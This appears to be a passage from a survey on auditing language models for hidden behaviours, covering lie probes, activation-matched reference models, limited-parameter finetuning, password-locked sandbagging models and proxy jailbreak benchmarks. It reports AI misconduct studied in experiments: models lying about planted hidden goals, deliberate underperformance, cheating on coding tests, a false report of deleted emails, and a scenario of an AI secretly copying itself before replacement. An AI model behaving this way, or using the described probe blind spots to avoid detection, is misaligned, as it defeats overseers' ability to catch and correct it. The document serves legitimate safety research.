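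Researchers tested two activation probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities the model assigns to certain words. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. The three methods scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on ordinary models told to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on models with planted behaviours. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

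A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven planted models of this kind and one of their own. They trained larger probes, which combine several layers and many tokens, on 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the assistant knowingly says something false. Most of the falsehoods contradict something stated earlier in the conversation. The researchers then asked each planted model whether it had a particular hidden goal, which was only sometimes its real one, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another. For five of the eight models, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. On two others it scored 0.81 and 0.83, and on the last only 0.63.

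These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because balanced accuracy depends on where the tester sets the threshold and AUROC does not. The test also left out the harder cases. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, and honest denials that the monitor accepted. They hid that reasoning from the probe.

An even simpler method did about as well as the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Across the eight models, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the probe had 0.908. Developers should therefore try the comparison before building anything more elaborate.

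Both methods also need a tester who already suspects the right goal. The email company could ask its assistant whether it ever sends messages without approval and use a lie probe on the denial, but only after somebody had thought of unapproved messages. A lie probe is therefore more useful for checking an auditor's guesses than for producing them. In the AuditBench experiments, activation tools also helped automated investigators less than a good supply of varied prompts did.

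### When there is nothing for a deception probe to find

A deception probe looks for a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. A model can behave badly without this conflict, either because it has come to accept a false statement as true or because it produces the behaviour automatically. For example, if an assistant treats sending an email as a normal part of finishing a task, it isn't concealing anything when it sends one, so a probe for lying may not detect it.

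This possibility also makes the probes hard to test. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) contrast a stick insect, whose body shape misleads predators, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. They ask whether a sleeper agent is more like the poker player or an animal with a conditioned response. If it is more like the animal, a probe that catches it may fail on a model that plans to deceive. To find out, researchers would need examples they could confidently label as strategic deception, and the paper argues that there are not yet enough of these.

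The worst result in the FAR.AI study, by Hollinsworth and colleagues, was an AUROC of 0.63 for a model with a planted goal of deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. The researchers argue that the probe worked properly and that the model did not believe it had this goal when they asked. They report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model's bad answers. That is reasonable evidence, but a tester who explains every miss this way could never discover that a probe had failed.

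Another of their models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs but behaves normally with customers on the free tier. When the system prompt said that the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the probe caught only 2% of its false denials. A tester with a free account would have concluded that the model had no hidden goal, so testers who use a probe still need to find the context that triggers the behaviour.

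Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will become one of several tools that help auditors decide where to look, for which a moderate signal is enough. They think detectors are well short of being able to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence.

### How a high AUROC can hide weak detection

Even when the activations contain a clear signal, a probe may catch few cases at a threshold that is practical for a developer. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, under pressures such as a limit on searches. In one task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its searches without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every email thread the user wanted removed. The researchers trained a probe to detect such false reports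 and tested it on 332 records of Gemini models at work, 37 of which contained a false report.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. The next table shows how many of the 37 false reports it caught at three thresholds, and what the same rates would mean for the email company if 20 of its 2 million sessions contained an unapproved message.

| False-alarm rate | False reports caught | Email company: false alarms | Email company: real cases caught |
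|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 20,000 | about 4 of 20 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 40,000 | about 11 of 20 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 100,000 | 20 of 20 |

The AUROC is so high because it averages the catch rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. If a test catches everything once the false-alarm rate reaches 5%, its AUROC is at least 0.95, however badly it does below 5%. But a company that monitors millions of sessions needs a false-alarm rate below 5%, and probably well below 1%. Developers should compare probes by their catch rate at the false-alarm rate they intend to use.

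The table's figures are also less precise than they look. With only 37 cases, the 95% interval around 56.8% runs from roughly 40% to 70%. The catch rates count whole tasks, while the false-alarm rates count single turns. Tasks averaged 16 turns, each of which could set off an alarm, so more than 2% of honest tasks may be flagged at the middle threshold. The AUROC implies that the share is at most about 5%. At that threshold, the probe missed 16 of the 37 false reports (43%), and each of these scored below every honest task the probe flagged. Only 2.1% of all pairs of a false report and an honest task are in the wrong order, so the share of honest tasks flagged cannot be more than 2.1/43.

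Outsiders cannot see Gemini's activations, so Zhang and colleagues gave the records of Gemini's work to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead. Their probe can detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash picks up from the text, so the experiment also does not show that Gemini's own activations reveal a false report.

Small mistakes in setting a probe's threshold can matter as much as the quality of the probe. Cooney and colleagues rechecked a widely cited 2025 probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

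### Training a probe on a handful of cases

The sleeper-agent probe needed no examples of flawed code. A probe for one particular behaviour usually works better with real examples, but an audit may produce only three or four. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied how best to use so few in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

Researchers trained probes to recognise spam from one model's activations and dishonest answers from another's, using between one and ten positive examples. Developers have plenty of harmless examples, so the researchers compared training on all of these (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) with training on equal numbers of positive and harmless examples. For the five best types of probe, using all the harmless examples raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it raised the catch rate by 9.3 percentage points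 for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. When there were 50 or more positive examples, adding the extra harmless ones made almost no difference to the AUROC.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as having twice as many real ones. Increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. If an audit of the email assistant found four unapproved messages, the company could reasonably train a probe on those four, a few invented variations and thousands of ordinary sessions.

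It should not expect the published accuracy, though. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails the model classified correctly. Their results therefore apply to things the model already recognises. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, training on all the harmless examples lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 3 percentage points.

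With so few positive examples, a probe is especially prone to learning the wrong thing. It uses any difference between its two training sets, including ones the developer never noticed. Some probes look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI agent will read, such as an email telling the agent to forward a password. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports that simple statistics about the conversation, mainly how far into it the text appears, identify the attacks in the standard test with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. A probe can therefore score very well without recognising attacks. Testing it on new examples from the same source does not reveal the problem, because they contain the same pattern. In the paper's tests, probes trained in the standard way flagged most of the harmless texts that closely resembled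 attacks.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) states the general rule that a probe's AUROC is evidence about a property only if the two groups being compared differ only in that property and in what the model writes as a result. The usual way to train a probe for collusion between AI agents breaks this rule because it compares agents that have a secret instruction to collude with honest agents that don't. The probe may detect the instruction rather than the decision to follow it.

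The email company would make the same mistake if it took its unapproved messages from an auditor's simulated mailbox and its ordinary sessions from real users, because the probe could learn to recognise simulated mailboxes rather than unapproved messages. To avoid this, the company could use the same mailbox and nearly the same request for both groups, and change only whether the user has approved the message.

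### Comparison with a reference model

All of these probes start from some idea of what to look for. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to avoid needing one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by comparing the suspect model with another that they assume is clean.

They take a public model as a reference and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. The training adjusts the reference to make this quantity as small as possible:

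(1/N) · Σ_x Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − m_l(x)‖²

Here N is the number of prompts, r_l(x) is the list of activations that the reference computes at layer l for prompt x, and m_l(x) is the suspect's list. The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. This method needs no examples of the hidden behaviour, unlike methods that train a model further on a suspected behaviour.

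The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure the difference that remains. One of their two scores is the distance itself, added up over the layers. The other ignores the size of the activations and compares only their direction:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(r_l(x), m_l(x))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose there is one layer with two activations, and the reference model gives (3, 4) for each of two prompts. If the suspect model gives (4, 3) for the first prompt, the cosine is 24/25 and the score is 0.04. If it gives (4, −3) for the second, the cosine is 0 and the score is 1, so an auditor would start with the second prompt.

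The researchers found that prompts related to the trigger also score highly, so an auditor does not have to guess the exact trigger. They trained one model to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. Ordinary mentions of Harry Potter did not set off the behaviour, and neither did an obsession with another story. Yet prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who saw both kinds of prompt near the top of the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

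To test the method more widely, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on a broad range of subjects, without telling it about any hidden behaviour. They used the same groups for 12 suspect models. For each suspect, Claude rated how closely every group related to the hidden behaviour, and the researchers checked whether the related groups came near the top of the method's ranking.

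Their measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), is 1 for a perfect ranking and falls as related groups appear further down. If only one group is related, the usual formula is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. Even a random order scores above zero, so the table includes the average for random orders.

| Suspect models | Random order | Direction score | Distance score |
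|---|---|---|---|
| Four planted models trained by the researchers | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.48 to 0.78 |
| Four planted models from other groups | 0.17 to 0.31 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.91 |
| Gemma-2, trained to fail tests unless given a password | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| OLMo 3, trained to cheat on coding tests | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5, censorship of political topics | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
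| DeepSeek, censorship of political topics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The method did better than chance on every suspect, but the perfect score for OLMo 3 is weaker evidence than it seems. Only one group was related to its behaviour, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. OLMo 3's later training had also used graded tasks almost entirely, so prompts about grading would probably have stood out even if it had not learned to cheat.

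The method was weakest on censorship, the only behaviour in the set that researchers had not planted. For DeepSeek, the result was little more than one standard deviation above chance, and none of the related groups reached the top ten. Two models are too few to show that the method fails on unplanted behaviours in general, but a developer looking for them should give the two censorship results more weight than the ten better results on planted behaviours.

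Several other limits follow from how the method works:

- A password or random string has no related prompts, so an auditor who does not have it is unlikely to find it. Gemma-2's password did not matter so much, because multiple-choice questions, on which it underperforms, stood out by themselves.
- If the reference model has the same hidden behaviour as the suspect, the two will agree and the score will stay low.
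- Two clean models from different developers may refuse different requests, which also produces high scores.
- Every ranking has a top, even for a harmless suspect. Auditors need to run the method on a control model as well, to learn how high its scores go.

All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models, and none reasoned at length before answering. Each audit requires training a complete reference model. The researchers compare the compute this takes to a short fine-tuning run. That is much more than a linear probe needs, and it grows with the size of the suspect model. A person must then work out what the top prompts have in common and question the model about it.

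The method also misses behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation. GPT-4o flattered people in everyday chats, so training the reference model on 10,000 everyday prompts would have taught it to imitate whatever produced the flattery, and the difference between the two models would have largely disappeared. For such common behaviours, a developer would do better to grade the model's replies directly.

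## Testing with a small amount of further training

An auditor may suspect a behaviour without finding any prompt that brings it out. The email company's auditors might have one transcript in which the assistant sent a message without approval, but be unable to reproduce it. If they can train a copy of the assistant on examples of the behaviour, they can measure how quickly it learns. A model that already behaves this way in some context should need less training to do so everywhere than a model that has never done it.

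### Password-locked models and Poser

Researchers first tried this on hidden capabilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform at their best only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn less from a single letter than from a whole program. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues compared several ways of unlocking such models, including prefilling and putting examples in the prompt, and found that fine-tuning worked best.

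Training can also improve an honest model, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team tried to identify them. Training on one correct example from the test restored the full performance of both, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. The second team classified only two of the five models correctly, compared with one before it was allowed to train them.

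Comparing how fast a suspect model and another model learn is more informative. In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) compared 18 models that always chose the harmless action in role-play scenarios with 18 that chose a harmful one when they were unlikely to be caught. They paired each model in one group with each in the other, giving 324 pairs, and trained both models in each pair to choose harmful actions in scenarios where both normally behaved well. After four training steps, they guessed that the faster learner was the one with the hidden behaviour.

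This was right for 90% of pairs when they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, here at a single layer. When they trained all the weights, it was right for only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding random noise to the models' activations did better, at 98%. But all the pairs came from 36 similar models, so none of these percentages is a reliable guide to other models.

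### Measuring how much a model has to learn

Later work measured how little training it takes to elicit a latent capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap between a model before fine-tuning and the same model fully fine-tuned. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of the gap.

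Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs in training:

EDL = Σ_i (ℓ_i − L)

Here ℓ_i is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer for example i just before training on it. L is the average of the same quantity for the finished model on new examples. Both are in bits, and the sum runs over the training examples.

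Suppose two models both give the correct answer a probability of 1/16 (4 bits) before training and 1/2 (1 bit) afterwards. Over eight training examples, the first model's values in bits are 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so its EDL is 3 bits. The second model's are 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so its EDL is 12 bits. Testing the models only before and after training would show no difference between them, but the first needed much less information to reach the same result. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one.

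Dispositions are harder to detect this way, because almost any chat model can flatter a user or invent a result. Both the suspect and the control have the capability, so the suspect can learn faster only if its tendency to use that capability also gives it a head start.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

Kane and colleagues test for this head start by restricting how many weights the training can change. Their method, limited-parameter finetuning, has five steps.

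1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour in ordinary situations. They don't need to contain the trigger.
2. Choose a random fraction p of the trainable weights and fine-tune only those, usually for 100 steps.
3. Have the model answer new prompts, and have a grader score how strongly each answer shows the behaviour.
4. Repeat the training with all the trainable weights, and divide the first score by the second.
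5. Do the same with a control model, or train the suspect on control behaviours that it is not believed to have.

The result of step 4 is

R = e(p)/e(1)

where e(p) is the average score after training the fraction p and e(1) is the average score after training all the trainable weights. The division allows for the fact that some behaviours are harder to learn than others. For the larger models, the trainable weights are those that LoRA adds, so 5% of them is a tiny share of the whole model.

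In an invented example, the email company trains its assistant on conversations in which an assistant sends messages without asking. The assistant scores 48 out of 100 when the company trains 5% of its weights and 80 when it trains all of them, so R is 0.6. An older assistant, which the company believes is free of the problem, scores 4 and 80, so its R is 0.05. The difference in R gives the company a reason to keep looking for the trigger.

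The comparison works only for some values of p. If training can change too few weights, neither model learns anything and both score close to zero. If it can change all of them, both models can learn the behaviour from scratch, and R is 1 for both by definition. In between, training may be able to spread an existing behaviour to new situations but not teach it from scratch. This probably also explains why *Poser*'s test worked much better with one small module than with all the weights.

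### Results on planted models

Kane and colleagues first planted five behaviours in copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to be triggered by a system prompt implying that nobody would review the answers. One behaviour was ignoring danger to the user. In one training example, a user who has not exercised for 12 years plans to run a marathon next month and asks which hotel to book. They trained the model to discuss hotels and ignore the danger when the trigger was present, but to warn the user when it was absent. The other behaviours were sycophancy, laziness, impulsive advice and arguing against the shutdown of AI systems. For each planted model, they also trained a control on similar prompts but always with good answers.

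Ten prompting attacks on each model, half using prefilling and half using text completion, did not distinguish the models with planted behaviours from their controls. But the grader counted only answers that confirmed the behaviour, described it or explained its cause, so a broad search of ordinary tasks might still have revealed the behaviours.

When the researchers trained 5% of the weights on 450 examples, the planted model scored higher than its control for all five behaviours. They then dropped the controls and trained every planted model on all five sets of examples. Four of the five models nearly reached their fully trained score on their own behaviour, but not on the others. The exception was laziness, which even the lazy model struggled to learn.

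These tests were easy in that the examples closely resembled the data used to plant the behaviours. An auditor of a real model would have only a rough idea of the behaviour, so the researchers also tested models from the AuditBench collection with examples that matched less closely. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, the examples showed an assistant endorsing a bookshop's new window display even though a trial had found that the display reduced visitors. For the model that invents sources on AI safety, the examples cited a real paper with a wrong author added.

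With 200 such examples per behaviour, all seven models tested learned faster than Qwen3-14B, the model they were built from. The gap was clearest when the researchers trained 10% to 20% of the LoRA weights. They had chosen the seven from 13 candidates using preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to trigger prompts, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The researchers excluded six models, including ones with general flattery and a subtle loyalty to Russia, so the result gives little evidence about weak or subtle dispositions.

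The control in this test, Qwen3-14B, is also imperfect because it had none of the extra training that the AuditBench models had received, and that training might make a model easier to change in general. The earlier experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because its controls had also received extra training and most planted models learned only their own behaviour quickly. A stricter test would compare each AuditBench model with another with a different behaviour.

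### Results on behaviours nobody planted

Google's Gemma3-27b-it sometimes writes as if in distress after several failed attempts at a puzzle. Kane and colleagues trained it on 450 distressed answers and on two control behaviours, replying in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. When they trained 5% of the LoRA weights, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both controls.

The size of that ratio is misleading, because Gemma scored 15 for distress before any training. Its score was 35 after training 5% of the weights and 39 after training all of them. An untrained Gemma would therefore have an R of 15/39, or 0.38. Subtracting the starting score gives

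(35 − 15)/(39 − 15) = 0.83

This is still far above the controls, which started at zero. But with all the weights trained, the score reached 61 after 20 steps and then fell to 39, so the ratio also depends on when the tester stops training. Testers should report the starting score and the two trained scores along with R.

The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is more convincing, because the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviours before training. Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that make it falsely claim to have run code. Kane and colleagues report that the same search found no prompt that made it lash out at a user in about a million attempts, and none that made it recommend hard drugs in about 920,000.

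| Behaviour | R with 5% of the LoRA weights | Smallest fraction at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have run code | 0.64 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.78) | 5% or less |
| Lashing out at the user | 0.00 | 10% |
| Recommending hard drugs | 0.00 | 15% |

The ranking agrees with the independent search, but there is another possible explanation. False claims to have run code might be easier to teach to any model, because they look much like ordinary helpful answers, while developers usually train models hard against abuse and dangerous advice. The researchers could have checked this by using the same three sets of examples to train a model that does not make such claims. They ran a similar check for Gemma's distress, with two other open models as controls. When they trained 15% to 25% of the weights, Gemma came closer to its fully trained score than either control did.

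### What the test costs

The AuditBench experiments took about 72 hours on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, or roughly 10 GPU-hours per behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models at seven values of p, five times each, for a total of 70 runs of about nine minutes. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $30 per behaviour. A developer who already knew which fraction to use could run only that fraction and the full training, which would take 20 runs and about three GPU-hours.

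Grading can cost more than training. In the Gemma and Qwen3.6 experiments, the models answered 50 prompts after every ten steps, giving about 500 answers per run. At one cent per judgement, grading 70 such runs would cost $350. Calculating R requires only the last 50 answers from each run, which would cost $35 to grade. Larger models take longer to train, and one run on Gemma used about an hour of GPU time. Someone must also write the examples and check that they show the right behaviour.

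The best fraction is hard to know in advance. For most of the first five planted models, the gap was widest at 3% to 10% of the weights, but for laziness it was widest at 10% to 50%. A tester who tries seven fractions and reports the one with the largest gap will sometimes report a gap that arose by chance. It is safer to choose the fraction using planted models built from the same base as the suspect model, then keep it fixed.

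### When to use it

The test suits an auditor who has a specific suspicion, cannot find the trigger and can train the model. It cannot replace the search for unknown behaviours, because someone has to guess the behaviour before writing the examples. It is also unnecessary for behaviours common enough to grade directly. To run the test, outsiders would need the model's weights or a modified version of the fine-tuning services that some developers sell.

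Nobody knows how close an auditor's guess about the hidden behaviour has to be. Loose matches worked for all seven AuditBench models, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one type of problem could unlock others, even those with a different password. But Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on examples from tests where it did its best did not restore its performance on the tests where it held back. An auditor with several plausible versions of a guess should therefore run the test on each.

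Kane and colleagues have not established the method's error rates or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Even if the seven AuditBench models were a random sample of similar models, seven successes out of seven would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 65%. To measure false alarms, a developer would need to run the test on many models with harmless extra training and count how often they learned a bad behaviour faster than their controls.

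The most useful test for the email company would train both the current and older assistants on unapproved messages and on an unrelated behaviour. If only the current assistant learns quickly, and only from the unapproved messages, general differences between the models or the behaviours are unlikely to explain the result. The company should then spend more on searching for the trigger, which the test does not reveal, and on estimating how often it occurs in real use. If neither assistant learns quickly, the company has weak evidence against its suspicion. If both learn quickly, the older assistant may have the same problem, and the company needs a different control.

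## Choosing a cheap proxy and deciding when to run the full audit

Few developers can run a full audit on every version of a model they train. If the email company trained 40 versions of its assistant in a year and audited each for two weeks, the audits would take 80 weeks. The company needs a proxy test quick enough to run on all 40, and a rule for deciding which versions also get a full audit.

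A proxy takes fewer resources to run than a full audit because it leaves something out, and it tends to miss the failures that depend on what it leaves out.

| What the proxy uses | What this saves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer test items | Model time and grading | Rare behaviours, and contexts no longer in the test |
| Shorter interactions | Simulated users and long transcripts | Behaviour that develops over several messages |
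| A weaker attack | Hours of automated search | Failures that only a persistent attacker reaches |
| A cheaper grader | Reading by experts or large models | Harm without the signs that the grader looks for |
| Questions about conduct | Simulated tools and tasks | Actions that differ from the model's answers |
| A test of a prerequisite skill | Trials with people or real systems | Whether the skill leads to harm |

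Many proxies make several of these cuts at once. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own. The index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Anyone choosing a model can look up the scores for free. But the email assistant could have a perfect score and still send unapproved messages, because its users' requests are harmless.

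### Fewer test items and cheaper graders

A test with a tenth of the items costs about a tenth as much, but a clean result rules out less. By the rule of three, 50 prompts with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. The industry consortium MLCommons has a standard safety test with more than 24,000 prompts in each language, and a clean run on 24,000 would lower that limit to 1 in 8,000. But *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) explains that each item in the standard test is one prompt and one reply, so adding more items can't reveal a failure that needs a second message.

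The developer's choice of which items to drop also matters. Dropping items at random only makes the result less precise. But if a developer drops the items that every earlier model passed, on the grounds that they don't help to tell models apart, the test can detect only familiar failures. OpenAI chose its difficult prompts because earlier models had failed on them, and those prompts missed a rise in extremist content.

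Changing the grader can change the result even more than changing the items. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer. The share was 100% when every answer without a phrase from a list of refusals counted as harmful, 80% with a second automated grader, and 50% with a third that uses a more specific definition of harm. People who read the answers flagged by the third grader mostly agreed with it, but this check doesn't show how many harmful answers it missed.

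The phrase list counts gibberish as harmful, and it would count an answer that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions as a refusal. Language models used as graders make subtler mistakes of the same kind. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such a model may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, and may favour longer answers or models from its own developer.

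Refusals can also be the wrong thing to count. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a claim about safety is only as sound as the test behind it. Its example, quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, is a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on refusals, but "when a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Refusal rates do carry some information, though they don't show what a model said when it didn't refuse. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares scientific agents with the language models inside them, and in several cases where attacks succeeded much more often on the agent, the agent also refused less often.

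### When cheap attacks predict expensive ones

A weaker attack can be a good proxy for a stronger one. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested 33 small open models, most with fewer than 10 billion weights. For each of 300 harmful requests, six automated methods together produced 727 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The attack succeeded if any of these prompts drew a harmful answer. The attack took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an Nvidia H100 chip.

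The simplest proxy test sent each request unchanged, which took about a second per request. Another, the embedding-space attack, changed the numbers that represent the input words inside the model instead of the words themselves. It took about five seconds per request and requires the model's weights. Testing all 300 requests on one model takes 5 minutes with the unchanged requests, 25 minutes with the embedding-space attack and about 144 GPU-hours with the full set of attacks. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, these cost about 25 cents, $1.25 and $430.

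Beyer and colleagues report that the cheap attacks predicted the success rate of the full set with a linear correlation of 0.86 and a rank correlation of 0.97 (0.87 and 0.94 in an earlier version of the paper). Linear correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, while rank correlation measures only how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. In the earlier version, the unchanged requests gave the best ranking but a weak linear correlation, because they succeeded less than 5% of the time on all but the weakest models.

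A developer can't tell from a correct ranking how bad any of the models is. Suppose three models comply with 0.3%, 1% and 3% of unchanged requests. The full set of attacks might succeed against them 1%, 2% and 4% of the time, or 60%, 80% and 99% of the time. The rank correlation is perfect in both cases, but a developer might release all three models in the first case and none in the second. Ranking is enough for choosing between versions of a model during training, and Beyer and colleagues found that the proxy attacks could rank versions of a Llama 3 model from different stages of safety training. To decide on a release, a developer also has to run the full set of attacks on a few models to see what success rates the proxy scores correspond to.

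The ranking becomes unreliable when cheap attacks rarely succeed. If a model complies with 0.3% of unchanged requests, a test with 50 requests has a 14% chance of showing any failure, and one with 300 has a 59% chance. Several robust models may therefore score zero. Beyer and colleagues recommend more than 50 requests for their models and expect the number to grow as models become more robust, so a developer of a well-protected commercial model may need thousands. Other researchers had also specially hardened some of the models they tested against attack. Successive updates to one product probably differ much less, so they would be harder to rank with a proxy.

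### Single messages and whole conversations

Cutting a conversation to one message may change the ranking. Anthropic objects to single-prompt tests because people get harmful information out of a model gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly to the fifth. Business Standard describes an example in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The questions look harmless individually but together reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and react to each answer, and failing the tested model if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate.

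Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran both kinds of test on commercial models for Cisco, which sells security products, and found that they ranked the models differently. Cisco gives these success rates for the attacks:

| Model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

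Having more attempts could explain part of the increase, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. Ten independent attempts with a 2.74% chance each would succeed at least once 24% of the time, almost exactly GPT-5.4's rate. But the weakest Claude model on single messages, at 3.64% per attempt, would reach 31% after ten attempts, and no Claude model went above 16.20%. GPT-5.4 looked about as safe as the Claude models on single messages but clearly less safe in conversation, so a buyer who relied on the short test could have chosen the wrong model.

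Before adopting a short test, developers can measure how much it misses compared with the full one. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests AI companions by having another model play a user who pressures the companion, which isn't told what is being tested. It generates all 1,300 dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns, then compares the failure rates. If a developer made the same comparison on a few models and found that three turns ranked them in the same order as seven, it could use three turns for routine tests.

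### Questions about conduct and conduct itself

The quickest way to test how a model would behave is to describe a situation and ask. One public test casts the model as a babysitter and offers two actions, one of which would expose the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to such questions are a poor guide to what the same model does as an agent, when it runs inside a scaffold (software that feeds it information and carries out its actions). They point to four differences between the two settings.

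- Input: A questionnaire states the important facts in a few sentences, while an agent has to find them among emails, files and chat messages.
- Output: A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers. An agent puts together its own course of action, and each step may look harmless.
- Interaction: A questionnaire ends after one answer, but an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts over many steps.
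- Internal processing: A scaffold can prompt the model to make plans and give it a memory, which changes how it arrives at a decision.

In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it would. A working agent would learn of the replacement from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would ask it whether it would copy itself.

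Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, even when no one tried to get around their safeguards. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. These results are good evidence that rates of harmful behaviour differ between chat and agentic tasks. They are weaker evidence that models' answers are useless as a proxy, because a proxy can give the wrong rate and still rank models correctly. Psychologists face the same problem with personality questionnaires, and they check whether people who describe themselves as extraverted behave that way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that it is an open empirical question whether models' answers predict their behaviour as agents, and they call their evidence preliminary.

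Until somebody has checked a particular questionnaire against agents' behaviour, a developer should give more weight to bad answers than to good ones. If the email assistant says that it would send a message without approval, the company has learned with little effort that it should investigate. The company learns little from a denial, because the assistant may simply be giving the answer people want.

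Tests with tools and realistic tasks have their own problems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that expanding a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many sources of variation to the result. A test in a simulated mailbox therefore needs more repetitions than a questionnaire, and each repetition takes more work.

### Written tests and the laboratory

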